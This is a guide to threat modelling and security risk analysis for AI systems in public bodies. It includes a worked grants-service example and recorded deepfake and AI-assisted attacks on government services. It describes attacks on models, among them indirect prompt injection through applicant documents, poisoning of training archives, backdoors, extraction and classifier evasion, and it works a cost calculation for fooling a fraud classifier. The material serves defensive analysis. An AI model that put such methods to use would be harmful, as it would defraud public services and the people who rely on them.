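# Threat modelling and security risk analysis for AI systems in government

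## What threat modelling is, and what AI and public duties add to it

Threat modelling is the structured search for ways someone could attack a system. Security risk analysis means ranking those threats and deciding what to do about them. Both come from ordinary computing. Engineers drew "attack trees" in the 1990s to trace the routes an intruder might take, and in 1999 two Microsoft security specialists wrote STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that many teams still use. Governments now run many systems that contain machine-learning models, which take their behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's rules. The older methods still apply to these systems with some adjustment, and the duties of a public body change what counts as a serious failure.

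### The vocabulary and the four questions

A pensions office that lets pensioners change their bank details by phone illustrates the basic terms. An asset is something of value that the office must protect, here its list of bank details. A threat is a way someone or something could harm an asset. For example, a fraudster could phone the office, pose as a pensioner and get the clerk to redirect the payments. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed. Here, the clerk asks callers only for a name and date of birth, which are both easy to find.

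Risk combines a threat with its likelihood and consequences. If two such calls succeed each month, and each costs a pensioner £800, the office can compare that risk with others it faces. A control is a measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful. For example, the office might ring the pensioner back on the number it already holds before it changes anything. That will not stop a relative who lives with the pensioner and answers the phone. The risk that remains after a control is applied is called residual risk, and someone with the authority to accept it has to decide whether to do so.

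People often use "threat" and "risk" interchangeably in conversation, but doing so in written documents can cause problems. A risk register entry that reads "fake callers" names only a threat. Nobody can rank it against the leaking roof over the server room until someone adds how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

Practitioners usually organise the work around four questions:

1. What are we building?
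2. What can go wrong?
3. What will we do about it?
4. Did we do it well?

A team answers "what are we building?" by describing the system, often with a drawing of its users, processes and data stores and the data that flows between them. It looks for what can go wrong by working through that description with a checklist such as STRIDE, or by starting from the organisation's mission with a method such as OCTAVE Allegro (2007). The team then chooses controls or records a decision to accept the risk. It checks the work by testing it. For example, the pensions office could have its own staff ring the line and try to cheat it. Checking also includes going back to the beginning when the system changes.

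### Two meanings of "threat model"

Security practitioners use "threat model" to mean the analysis just described, which covers the whole system, including the software, people, suppliers and building. In machine-learning research, the term means only a paper's assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

Researchers studying the security of image-labelling programs often assume that the attacker wants the program to give a wrong label, has a full copy of it, and can change each pixel only slightly. Formally, the attacker may replace an image x with any image x′ for which |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, where ε is a small number the researchers choose. Their proofs and measurements apply only to attackers who fit these assumptions, not to one who covers a third of the picture with a sticker or bribes a clerk.

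The difference matters most when a public body buys an AI system. If a supplier reports 95% accuracy "under attack", that figure covers one kind of attacker with one set of powers. The buyer still has to work out whether anyone with a reason to cheat the service would attack it that way. Such research results are evidence about particular attacks, which practitioners need to weigh as part of their wider analysis.

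### How a model works and how people attack it

An attacker can target a model in two phases, training and inference. In training, a developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples well. Inference is running the finished model on new inputs. A classifier sorts inputs into categories; a benefits agency might use one to separate claims to pay from claims to check. A language model learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it, so it can summarise a case file or draft a letter.

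An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending email or editing records, through software tools. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* describes agents that already help the US Department of Veterans Affairs collect patient information at its virtual contact centre, and others that process customer requests at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An executive at Salesforce, which supplies the agents to the IRS, said they will not pay out funds or make final decisions, a limit that is a control in the vocabulary above.

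The main families of attack on models are these:

- Evasion attack: someone alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer.
- Data poisoning: someone corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
- Backdoor: someone hides behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Model extraction: someone copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times.
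- Membership inference: someone works out whether a given person's record was in the training data.
- Prompt injection: someone writes text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document or web page that the model reads.

### Why ordinary software analysis falls short

*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), written for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology by Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University, classes a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because the system contains AI, and as a software vulnerability if it would remain with the AI removed. A web form that lets one applicant open another's file has a software vulnerability. A scoring model has an AI vulnerability if claimants can change their score by rewording a job description, and an analyst could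 read every line of the surrounding code without finding it.

The model learns from data how to separate suspicious claims from honest ones, so there is no written rule to inspect. The data also needs the protection that a software team would normally give its source code, because anyone who can write to this year's case archive may be able to shape next year's model.

A model's errors are also statistical. A classifier that handles 100,000 claims a year and gets 98% of them right still gets 2,000 wrong, and its developers may fairly call that a success. But the accuracy figure is an average over the claims that happen to arrive, so it doesn't show how the model performs on claims an attacker chooses. Someone who discovers one type of false claim that the model always accepts can submit it 500 times.

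Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line can correct it and run the tests, but a model may have billions of weights, and usually no single one of them corresponds to the mistake. Retraining may remove the error but introduce others. In practice, much of the repair happens around the model, through filters, human checks and limits on what its output can trigger. Models also degrade as the world comes to differ from their training data, so their owners retrain them periodically, and each retraining puts the last security analysis slightly out of date. Researchers had given distribution and maintenance little attention when the British review appeared. Of the 100 or so publications it covered, only seven dealt with those stages, compared with 22 on collecting and preparing data. However, the review's search closed in February 2024, and the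 field has grown a good deal since.

Ordinary security flaws still matter, and a department would be wrong to study prompt injection while neglecting its passwords. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* reports that a British pilot, Project Dromos, used AI tools to search 18 government departments for vulnerabilities and found more than 1,300. The government said it had fixed all the critical ones and had seen no sign that anyone had exploited any of them. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, adds that the country's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, none of which relied on new kinds of weakness.

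### What differs in a public body

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) lists four constraints on public bodies: they must account for their decisions democratically, work within fixed budget cycles, respect civil service employment protections and serve everyone. There is little doubt that public bodies face these constraints, but the paper's claims about which constraint causes which failure are tentative, because they are based on existing literature and have not yet been tested with interviews or case studies.

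The duty to serve everyone is clearest when a service stops. In late November 2026, after an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, the department took its online welfare and pensions services down as a precaution. Martin reported on December 1 that they were still down, although payments continued. Unlike a shopper whose usual website fails, a pensioner cannot go elsewhere to claim a state pension. The same duty rules out some controls that a company could adopt without much thought, such as refusing applicants who do not own a smartphone.

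Public bodies must also justify their decisions. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of US agencies, notes that an administrator can trace the logic behind an odd database result step by step, but when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce. Governments have already faced consequences for decisions they could not defend. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, cites the algorithm that estimated British school grades in 2020, which favoured private-school pupils, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which generated false debts. Both failures happened without an attacker, who would make the problem worse, because an agency that cannot reconstruct a decision made without interference will struggle to show which decisions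 someone tampered with.

Government agencies receive money slowly and in fixed amounts. Brookings notes that the US federal budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies have to guess at AI capabilities well in advance. Prices also change in that time. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* quotes the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, the US audit body, who expects federal AI use to slow as introductory discounts end and agencies start paying for the volume of data their models process. When an agency pays by volume, an attacker who floods its AI service with long documents can use up its budget as well as overload its server.

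Salahuddin and colleagues argue that standard government procurement covers cost, the supplier's stability and performance under the contract, but not where the training data came from, how long the supplier keeps the agency's data or how well the model resists attack. This omission is serious where suppliers do most of the building. Brookings found contractors involved in 72% of fully deployed US federal AI uses, though most entries in the inventory give no details about development.

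Finally, people have little choice about providing much of the data. Tax law compels them to report their income, and anyone who applies for a disability benefit must describe the disability or go without the money. They cannot choose an agency with better security. An analyst should therefore give more weight to some attacks that look academic. For example, learning that a person's record helped to train a model that assesses disability claims may reveal that the person made a claim, which is more serious than learning that their record helped to train a film-recommendation model.

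### How much AI governments use

The newest US federal inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses of AI. Sources agree on that total but not on how much it grew. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The lower 2024 figure may come from an earlier, less complete tally. Some of the growth also reflects changes in reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

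The total includes planned, pilot, working and retired systems. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status had not got past the pilot stage. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and it can undercount uses even at the agencies it covers. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* reports that the bureau has 139 approved uses, more than twice the number it lists publicly.

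Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses "high-impact", which requires them to follow minimum risk-management practices. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about those practices. The label applies where an AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who conducted the Brookings analysis, called that test "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies dropped the higher-risk designation from 32 uses, including machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. A security analyst has reason to be wary of relying on the label, because someone who can make such a tool rank a genuine threat as trivial has gained a great deal, even if an official makes the final decision. The problem extends beyond law enforcement. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push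 to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration has told that agency to classify its high-impact uses better.

Britain publishes fewer entries because its records cover a narrower range of tools. Its central repository held 125 records when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared in 2026. According to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the records are for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, so a program that only tidies up internal minutes would not qualify. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that departments have published records for every such tool they had identified by March 2025, but this excludes their associated public bodies.

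In *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration*, Arias Sierra counted 1,805 AI cases across Europe in a European Commission dataset as of March 4, 2026. These include 135 from the United Kingdom and others from outside the EU. The Commission's researchers describe the dataset as a work in progress, and it is more a collection of known examples than a census.

Official registers do not record the AI tools that staff use on their own initiative. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), based on 31 interviews in eight administrations, describes civil servants who use commercial AI tools outside official channels, often because the tools save them time. The interviews are too few to show how common this is, but each such use can send case material to a company with which the administration has no contract. A team that starts its threat model from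 the official list of systems will miss these uses.

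## Describing the system, its suppliers and its trust boundaries

To answer the first question, "what are we building?", the team draws a data flow diagram showing the system's users, processes, data stores and data flows. In later steps the team works through this diagram piece by piece, so it will probably never analyse a component it left out.

### Drawing the diagram

In the conventional notation for data flow diagrams, a rectangle stands for an external entity such as a user, a circle for a process, two parallel lines for a data store and an arrow for a data flow (*Secure human oversight of AI*, 2025). Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parties or components that the team trusts to different degrees. According to *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), the original diagrams had only the first four elements, and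 trust boundaries were added later for security work.

*Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) defines a trust boundary as the change in security assumptions between the two sides. People often confuse the boundary with the connection that crosses it. A cable between two databases crosses no boundary if the same staff run both under the same rules, but it does if another company takes over one of them.

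*Performing threat modelling*, the Government Security Group's guidance for UK government services, recommends drawing the system in workshops with people who know its hardware, software and data, a few components at a time. A team can start with the users and outside organisations, then add the processes and data stores, and label each arrow with the data it carries. According to teaching notes from Edinburgh Napier University, every flow must start or end at a process. If an arrow runs straight from one database to another, the diagram is missing the program that copies the data.

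The team then draws a boundary wherever the owner, the permissions or the security policy changes. The UK Health Security Agency's *Threat modelling deliverables* also specifies that the diagram should show how sensitive the data is. None of this requires special software. *Conducting a STRIDE-based threat analysis* (2024), written for local councils by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), advises that even a rough box-and-line sketch is clearer than no diagram.

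### The grants service

The Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model* describes a fictional British department that awards grants to small firms and sole traders in AI and robotics. Applicants use the website of its Grant Management Service to apply, track their applications and submit a final report. Staff screen the applications, assign them to reviewers, and award and pay the grants. The service contains no AI itself. It is based on a software-as-a-service product, which the department's IT team administers, and it handles bank details and information about applicants' business and personal finances. The Cyber Unit lists 14 threats to the service.

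From here on, the worked example adds two invented components to the system. One is a fraud classifier, which the department trains on past applications labelled with staff decisions and retrains every year. The classifier scores each new application, and staff check the high-scoring ones more closely.

The other is a language model that a vendor hosts. The department's software assembles a prompt for it from standing instructions, the application with its attachments, and any relevant scheme rules and past cases. The model recommends an outcome, writes notes to the case file and emails applicants about missing documents, which makes it an agent. A grants officer still makes the award and releases the money.

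The service receives 40,000 applications a year and the average award is £8,000 (both figures are invented). At about 160 applications each working day, a busy officer may be tempted to accept a recommendation without opening the file. Each fraudulent application that gets through costs £8,000 on average.

These are the flows that cross a trust boundary:

| Data | From | To | What changes at the boundary |
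|---|---|---|---|
| Application and attachments | Applicant | Case files | The applicant chose every word and may be lying |
| Past applications and decisions | Case archive | Training process | Old records start to determine how the classifier behaves |
| Prompt | Department's software | Vendor's model | Financial and personal data leaves the department's control |
| Recommendation and requested actions | Vendor's model | Department's tools | Text from outside can cause changes inside |
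| Case notes | Agent's file-writing tool | Case files | Officers may take a model's text for an established fact |
| Email | Agent's email tool | Applicant | Case data can leave under the department's name |
| Support access | Suppliers' engineers | Hosted systems | People whom the department does not employ can reach its data |

DSIT singles out remote supplier support, the last row, as something that councils frequently overlook.

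Another trust boundary lies inside the prompt. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of hosted language models and ranks the contents of a prompt by privilege, with the developer's instructions highest, then the user's input, then third-party material such as retrieved documents. Nothing in current models enforces this ranking, because all three reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. No barrier therefore separates a sentence in an applicant's business plan from the department's instructions. The team should still draw this boundary, as a reminder that any firm control has to go elsewhere, for example in a limit on what the email tool can send.

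### Assets that ordinary diagrams leave out

A conventional diagram will show the grants database and the staff accounts. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing agents, has the analyst build the diagram from architecture documents, source code and deployment settings and then read the assets off it. That works only if the drawing includes the parts peculiar to AI:

- **Training data.** The archive of past applications is confidential, and it also shapes the next classifier.
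- **Labels.** Someone who changes "fraudulent" to "honest" on old cases can alter the classifier without touching an application.
- **Feedback data.** If officers' corrections to the recommendations feed into later versions, they need the same protection as labels.
- **Weights.** A thief with a copy of the classifier can try out false applications on it in private until one scores well.
- **System prompt.** The language model's standing instructions may include scoring criteria that applicants would like to read.
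- **Retrieval store.** This is the collection of scheme rules and past cases that the software searches. A false rule placed here can enter hundreds of prompts.
- **Logs.** Records of prompts and outputs are the main evidence after an incident. They also hold a second copy of applicants' data, often with weaker access rules than the first.
- **Evaluation sets.** These are the cases that the department keeps back to test its models. If they leak into the training data, the accuracy figure loses its meaning.
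- **Tool permissions.** The agent can do whatever its accounts allow, whatever its instructions say. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises teams to document these permissions at the design stage.

These assets need more than secrecy. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a review of systems that combine several models, that a knowledge database must also be correct and available, since an attack that blocks updates leaves the model answering from stale information. Zhou and colleagues also count computing capacity, usage quotas and the bill as assets to protect.

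Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* counts users' trust as an asset, on the grounds that teams under-protect the abstract things whose loss does the most lasting damage. Data flow diagrams have no symbol for trust, so the team can add it to the asset list that accompanies the diagram and consider it when assessing the consequences of an attack.

### Treating training data as possibly compromised

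*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, by Marshall, Parikh and two other Microsoft specialists (2019), tells teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and whoever provides it. On that advice, the grants service's case archive should not be placed well inside the department's boundary, next to the training process, although most people sketching the service would put it there. In the paper's example, a company trains on oil prices from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices, and the company goes on training with no sign that anything is wrong.

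The department owns the grants archive, but applicants wrote most of it, so a fraudster can influence the classifier's training data without breaking into anything. Suppose a fraudster submits a type of forged invoice that the classifier scores as safe. Nobody investigates, the department pays, and the archive records the application as honest. The following year's classifier trains on that record and becomes a little more confident that such invoices are genuine.

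So the team draws a boundary between the archive and the training process. Following Marshall and colleagues, it then asks how anyone would notice that data crossing the boundary had been tampered with, whether the department could trace a bad record to the point where it entered, and whether the department could go back to an earlier version and retrain. The answers usually add elements to the diagram, such as a process that checks new records for odd patterns and a store of dated copies of the data and the model.

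A department with no other archive to train on can still use this one while distrusting it. It does have to plan for finding and removing bad records, which is much easier to arrange before the first training run than after the fifth. Marshall and colleagues also called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, but they wrote in 2019, before public bodies had language-model agents to worry about. A team can take their advice on boundaries without accepting that ranking.

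### Three ways to obtain a model

How much of the diagram a public body can fill in from its own knowledge depends on where the model came from.

| | Model it trains itself | Downloaded open-weight model | Vendor's hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Can inspect and correct it | Usually cannot see it | Usually cannot see it |
| Weights | Holds and can change them | Holds and can change them | Cannot see them |
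| Updates | Decides when to retrain | Decides when to install a new version | Vendor decides, within the contract |
| Prompts and outputs | Stay on systems it chooses | Stay on systems it chooses | Pass through the vendor's systems |
| Testing | Unlimited | Unlimited | Within the vendor's terms and prices |

Training a model gives the most control, but rarely complete control. The grants classifier depends on software libraries that other people maintain, and its training data has the weakness just described.

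An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The department can run it on its own machines, keep the version fixed and test it thoroughly. However, inspecting the weights reveals little about how the model was trained, so the downloaded model could contain a backdoor. Attackers can also download the model and practise attacks on it. If the developer fixes a flaw, the department's copy keeps the flaw until someone there installs the fix.

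A department that uses a hosted model controls the instructions, the retrieved documents and the tools the model may use, but takes the rest largely on trust. Zhou and colleagues note that a customer can see which model answered, and how much text it was charged for, only through the provider's interface. They assessed 50 defences and found no cryptographic or hardware defence against the provider that a customer could adopt without the provider's help. Customers also share machines, and researchers have inferred other customers' prompts from small differences in response time, which arise because the service reuses recent work.

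In a compromise that Zhou and colleagues describe as common in government, the vendor's model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. This narrows the gap in the last column of the table but does not reveal the training data. Buying through a reseller widens the gap, because the customer has to rely on the reseller's account of whose model it is supplying.

"The vendor" may also be several organisations. Banerjee and colleagues separate the owner of the computing platform, the owner of the model, the owners of the training data, the software developers and the hardware manufacturer. If the grants department buys its language model through a software firm that rents another company's cloud, the diagram needs a boundary for each of them. DSIT suggests that councils ask suppliers directly about such arrangements. It found that many council staff believed the security of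 each device had already been checked under national purchasing frameworks, when those frameworks involve assessing the supplier but not reviewing every product.

### Finding the AI tools that staff use unofficially

The diagram so far leaves out "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by staff on their own initiative. For example, a grants officer might paste an applicant's accounts into a free chatbot to get a summary. Salahuddin and colleagues explain that such use tends to go unrecorded because consumer tools do not appear on standard asset registers, and staff use of them falls outside the formal duties of the IT, security, legal and purchasing teams. The search for these tools therefore needs a named owner.

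Web logs are the obvious place to begin, but a case in the Australian state of Victoria shows their limits. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information regulator, OVIC, describes how a legal officer noticed that a court report about a child at risk read like a chatbot's writing. The department responsible then checked its logs for July to December 2023 and found that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website. The logs recorded the visits but not what employees typed.

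The department's other methods did little better. Its chief information officer emailed the 900 to ask for examples of how they used such tools, and ten replied. Senior staff reread 796 cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use, such as American spelling or strangely upbeat descriptions of families. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a chatbot or poor practice was to blame. An anonymous survey would probably have drawn more answers than an email to people whose browsing the department had just examined.

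Purchasing records are worth searching too. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* observes that many AI tools are cheap enough to avoid central IT checks, and that unofficial use continues even in agencies that provide approved tools. The team should also look for AI features that suppliers have switched on in software the department already owns, since these don't produce a new invoice or a visit to an unfamiliar website.

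Estimates of how many people use unapproved AI tools at work vary widely. Thomson Reuters found in 2026 that about 27% of government professionals used AI tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34% across industries. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports a figure of two-thirds of workers, and a 2025 survey by the security firm UpGuard, cited by Salahuddin and colleagues, found more than 80%. The highest figures are not specific to government.

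The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026), sponsored by Google, draws on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Citing the index, *Shadow AI Crisis* by Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, reports that 70% of public servants in agencies without approved tools use AI without their manager's knowledge, but the figure applies only to those agencies.

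The Victorian figure of almost 13% was measured, so it is more reliable than a survey answer, but it has errors in both directions. It includes people who looked at ChatGPT once out of curiosity, and it misses use on personal phones and use of all other chatbots. It is also three years old. A department planning its own search can reasonably expect to find some chatbot use, but should not assume any particular percentage.

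Once the team finds such a use, it draws it like any other flow and decides whether to stop it, replace it with an approved tool or allow it within limits. The Victorian regulator ordered the department to block 15 named tools for child protection staff and to scan regularly for new ones. OVIC's general rule for public bodies, in *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), is less drastic. It allows staff to enter information only if it is already public or approved for release, and expects the organisation to notify the regulator if they enter anything else.

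### Common faults

The most common shortcut is to draw the model as one box, with one arrow in and one arrow out. In the grants service, that box would hide the retrieval store, the software that assembles the prompt and the tools that write files and send email. Microsoft reports that AI systems often fail between components, where everyone assumed someone else was enforcing a limit. A workable rule is to split the box wherever two parts have different owners or permissions.

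Teams also tend to draw the system in daily operation and forget that it retrains, so the diagram lacks the archive, the labels and the path by which this year's applications affect next year's scores. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) recommends drawing the collection of training data even when another company trained the model. The paper's free diagram tool has 72 symbols for AI assets, which is far more than one diagram needs, but they are a useful reminder of what to include.

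A diagram can also show a human approval step that the system does not enforce. A design document may state that an officer approves every email, so the team draws an officer between the agent and the applicant. If the agent's account can send email without approval, the arrow should run directly from the agent to the applicant. The team can find out by checking the account's permissions or by trying to send an email from it without approval.

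Diagrams also go out of date. UKHSA's *Threat modelling* standard gives teams 30 days to update the threat model after a significant change. A new version of the vendor's model should count as a significant change to the grants service, even if nobody in the department has changed any code.

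## Profiling the attackers a public body faces

The data flow diagram shows where other people's data enters the grants service. An attacker profile describes who might be sending it, what they want and what they can do. Without profiles, a team tends to imagine one attacker who can do everything, which gives it no basis for prioritising threats.

### Writing a profile

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the vocabulary that most analysts now use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this taxonomy as AI 100-2, and the March 2025 edition is the current one. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A profile describes people, so it also needs their resources and their tolerance of being caught. That makes five entries:

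1. Goal: what the attacker wants from the service, in plain words, such as "a grant for a firm that does not exist". The team then matches it to a NIST category: an availability breakdown (stopping the service), an integrity violation (getting an output that suits the attacker) or a privacy compromise (extracting data or the model). For generative models NIST adds misuse, which means getting round the limits on what a model will do.
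2. Knowledge: a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and uses the system as any member of the public would. Grey-box covers the cases between, such as someone who knows the design but not the weights.
3. Access: whether the attacker can change the training data, the inputs, the weights or the source code, and whether they can query the model. For queries, the team records how many the attacker can make and what comes back. NIST also asks whether the attacker can choose the labels on any training examples they add.
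4. Resources: money, skill, time, accomplices and false identities.
5. Tolerance of being caught: what the attacker would lose, and whether they would mind.

The team can fill in most of the access entry from the diagram. A grant applicant controls an input to both models and, later, some of the training data, but never sees the fraud score, only whether the money arrives. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically evade a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries. In the grants service each query is an application, so 1,000 queries would be 2.5% of a year's total. Each would need its own plausible firm and bank account, so nobody is likely to run such a search on the live service.

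Resources and tolerance of being caught can go into a rough calculation. Suppose an attacker could develop a way of fooling the fraud classifier at a fixed cost C. It raises each false application's chance of success by d, the award is V, and the attacker submits N applications. The method pays if

N × d × V > C + q × L

where q is the added chance of being caught and L is what that would cost the attacker. Say C is £50,000, d is 0.3 and V is the average award of £8,000. Leaving q × L aside, each application brings in an extra £2,400, so the method pays from the 21st application onwards. A sole trader with one false claim would never bother, while a gang with 200 invented firms would make £480,000. The figures are guesses, but writing them down shows which guess the conclusion depends on.

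### Recorded attacks on public-sector AI

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies that include an attack on the face-recognition service of Shanghai's tax office. Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, explains that the attackers used a virtual camera app to present a generated video to the service. The service accepted the impersonation, and the attackers used their access to send invoices to supposed clients. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people with a shell company began the scheme in 2018 and collected $77 million.

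American benefit agencies faced cruder versions of the same attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that checks identities for several state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People seeking pandemic unemployment benefits wore masks, showed pictures of someone else or used deepfakes, which are synthetic images or video of a real person. Most of these attempts may have failed. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

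In May 2025 Brazil's Federal Police acted against a group that had entered about 3,000 accounts on gov.br, the national portal for public services. Souza Júnior (2025), in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, lists deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks among the group's methods. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2025) reports that artificial blinks, smiles and head turns defeated the portal's "liveness" check, which is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. The group took money owed to beneficiaries and obtained loans through the social security app. Neither source gives a total loss.

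NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* describes a similar case that reached the Indian police in April 2026. Police accuse four people in Gujarat of making deepfake videos with blinking eyes and using them against the checks that protect Aadhaar, the national identity system. They could then change the phone number on a victim's record, receive the victim's one-time passcodes, open bank accounts and apply for loans. In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a man over 38 deepfake attempts on video identity checks, after his deepfake briefly failed during a call. His target was a private issuer of digital certificates, as Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) explains, but public bodies that accept such certificates are exposed to the same fraud.

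All of these attacks fooled, or tried to fool, a face check. This is partly because passing a face check often gives a stranger direct access to money, and partly because such frauds get noticed: a victim who receives a demand for a loan they never took out will complain. If a classifier passes a forged grant application, no individual loses money and the department may never find out. The cases therefore show that criminals will go to some trouble to deceive a model that controls access to money, but they are poor evidence of how often people deceive models where the fraud is less likely to be noticed.

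Recorded poisoning attacks are rarer still. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues cite hit a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of them run by a public body. An analyst also can't treat every ATLAS entry as a crime, since the catalogue includes exercises. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes one by a biometrics company's own test team.

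### Ordinary attacks carried out with AI

News reports often use "AI attack" both for attacks on AI systems and for ordinary attacks in which the intruder uses AI. The test that separates AI vulnerabilities from software ones also applies here, namely whether the attack would still succeed if the target had no AI. An intruder who steals a clerk's password with a convincing email written by a chatbot doesn't need the target to have AI, so that attack is an ordinary one. The deepfake cases fall into both groups because the attackers used AI to deceive an AI system.

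Attacks that pass this test change what each attacker can do, without adding new threats to the grants service's models. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the US audit body, concludes that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. In one of its examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attack used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to compromise devices with weak passwords and no second login check. In another example, from June, attackers used several AI agents in a laboratory to test malicious code against different security products and find out what escaped detection.

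The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on November 30, 2026 that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used agent software against federal, state and local bodies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA found that attackers use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as before, but that these tools let them try more organisations and more routes, faster. It did not say how many incidents there were.

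It is less clear how autonomous the attacks are. In July 2026, suspected Chinese operatives used freely available agents to attack Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves over four days. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI & Quantum Computing* reports that the attackers compromised 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, and that the security firm Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) covers the third-quarter findings of Google's threat researchers, who had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against a real target. But they had investigated a campaign in which an attacker's agents harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. They also named the cost of the best models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers.

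The resources entry in an attacker profile needs revising. Lack of skill used to be a fair reason to rule out a lone fraudster, but it is now a weak one. A small agency also can't rely on obscurity if trying one more target costs almost nothing. GAO has cited an academic study which found that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal credentials, by more than 95%. If the £50,000 method in the earlier calculation also became 95% cheaper, which is only an assumption, it would cost £2,500 and become profitable from the second application. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* forecasts that attackers will gain more than defenders in the near term because they will need less time, expertise and effort.

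AI changes attackers' access much less. A better chatbot does not give an applicant the classifier's weights or a view of its scores. AI helps attackers gain access mainly by making it easier to steal an authorised user's login.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Much research on attacking models assumes that the attacker can compute gradients. If s(x) is a classifier's score for an input x, the gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes with each feature of the input, (∂s/∂x₁, …, ∂s/∂xₙ). An attacker can use it to find which small changes to the input will help most. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute it exactly, or many queries to estimate it.

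Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers in practice use simpler methods than computing gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to look for phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector had marked about 9,000 samples as uncertain, most of which were unlike anything in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same study but put the number of uncertain samples at 4,600. They add that the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, whose makers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

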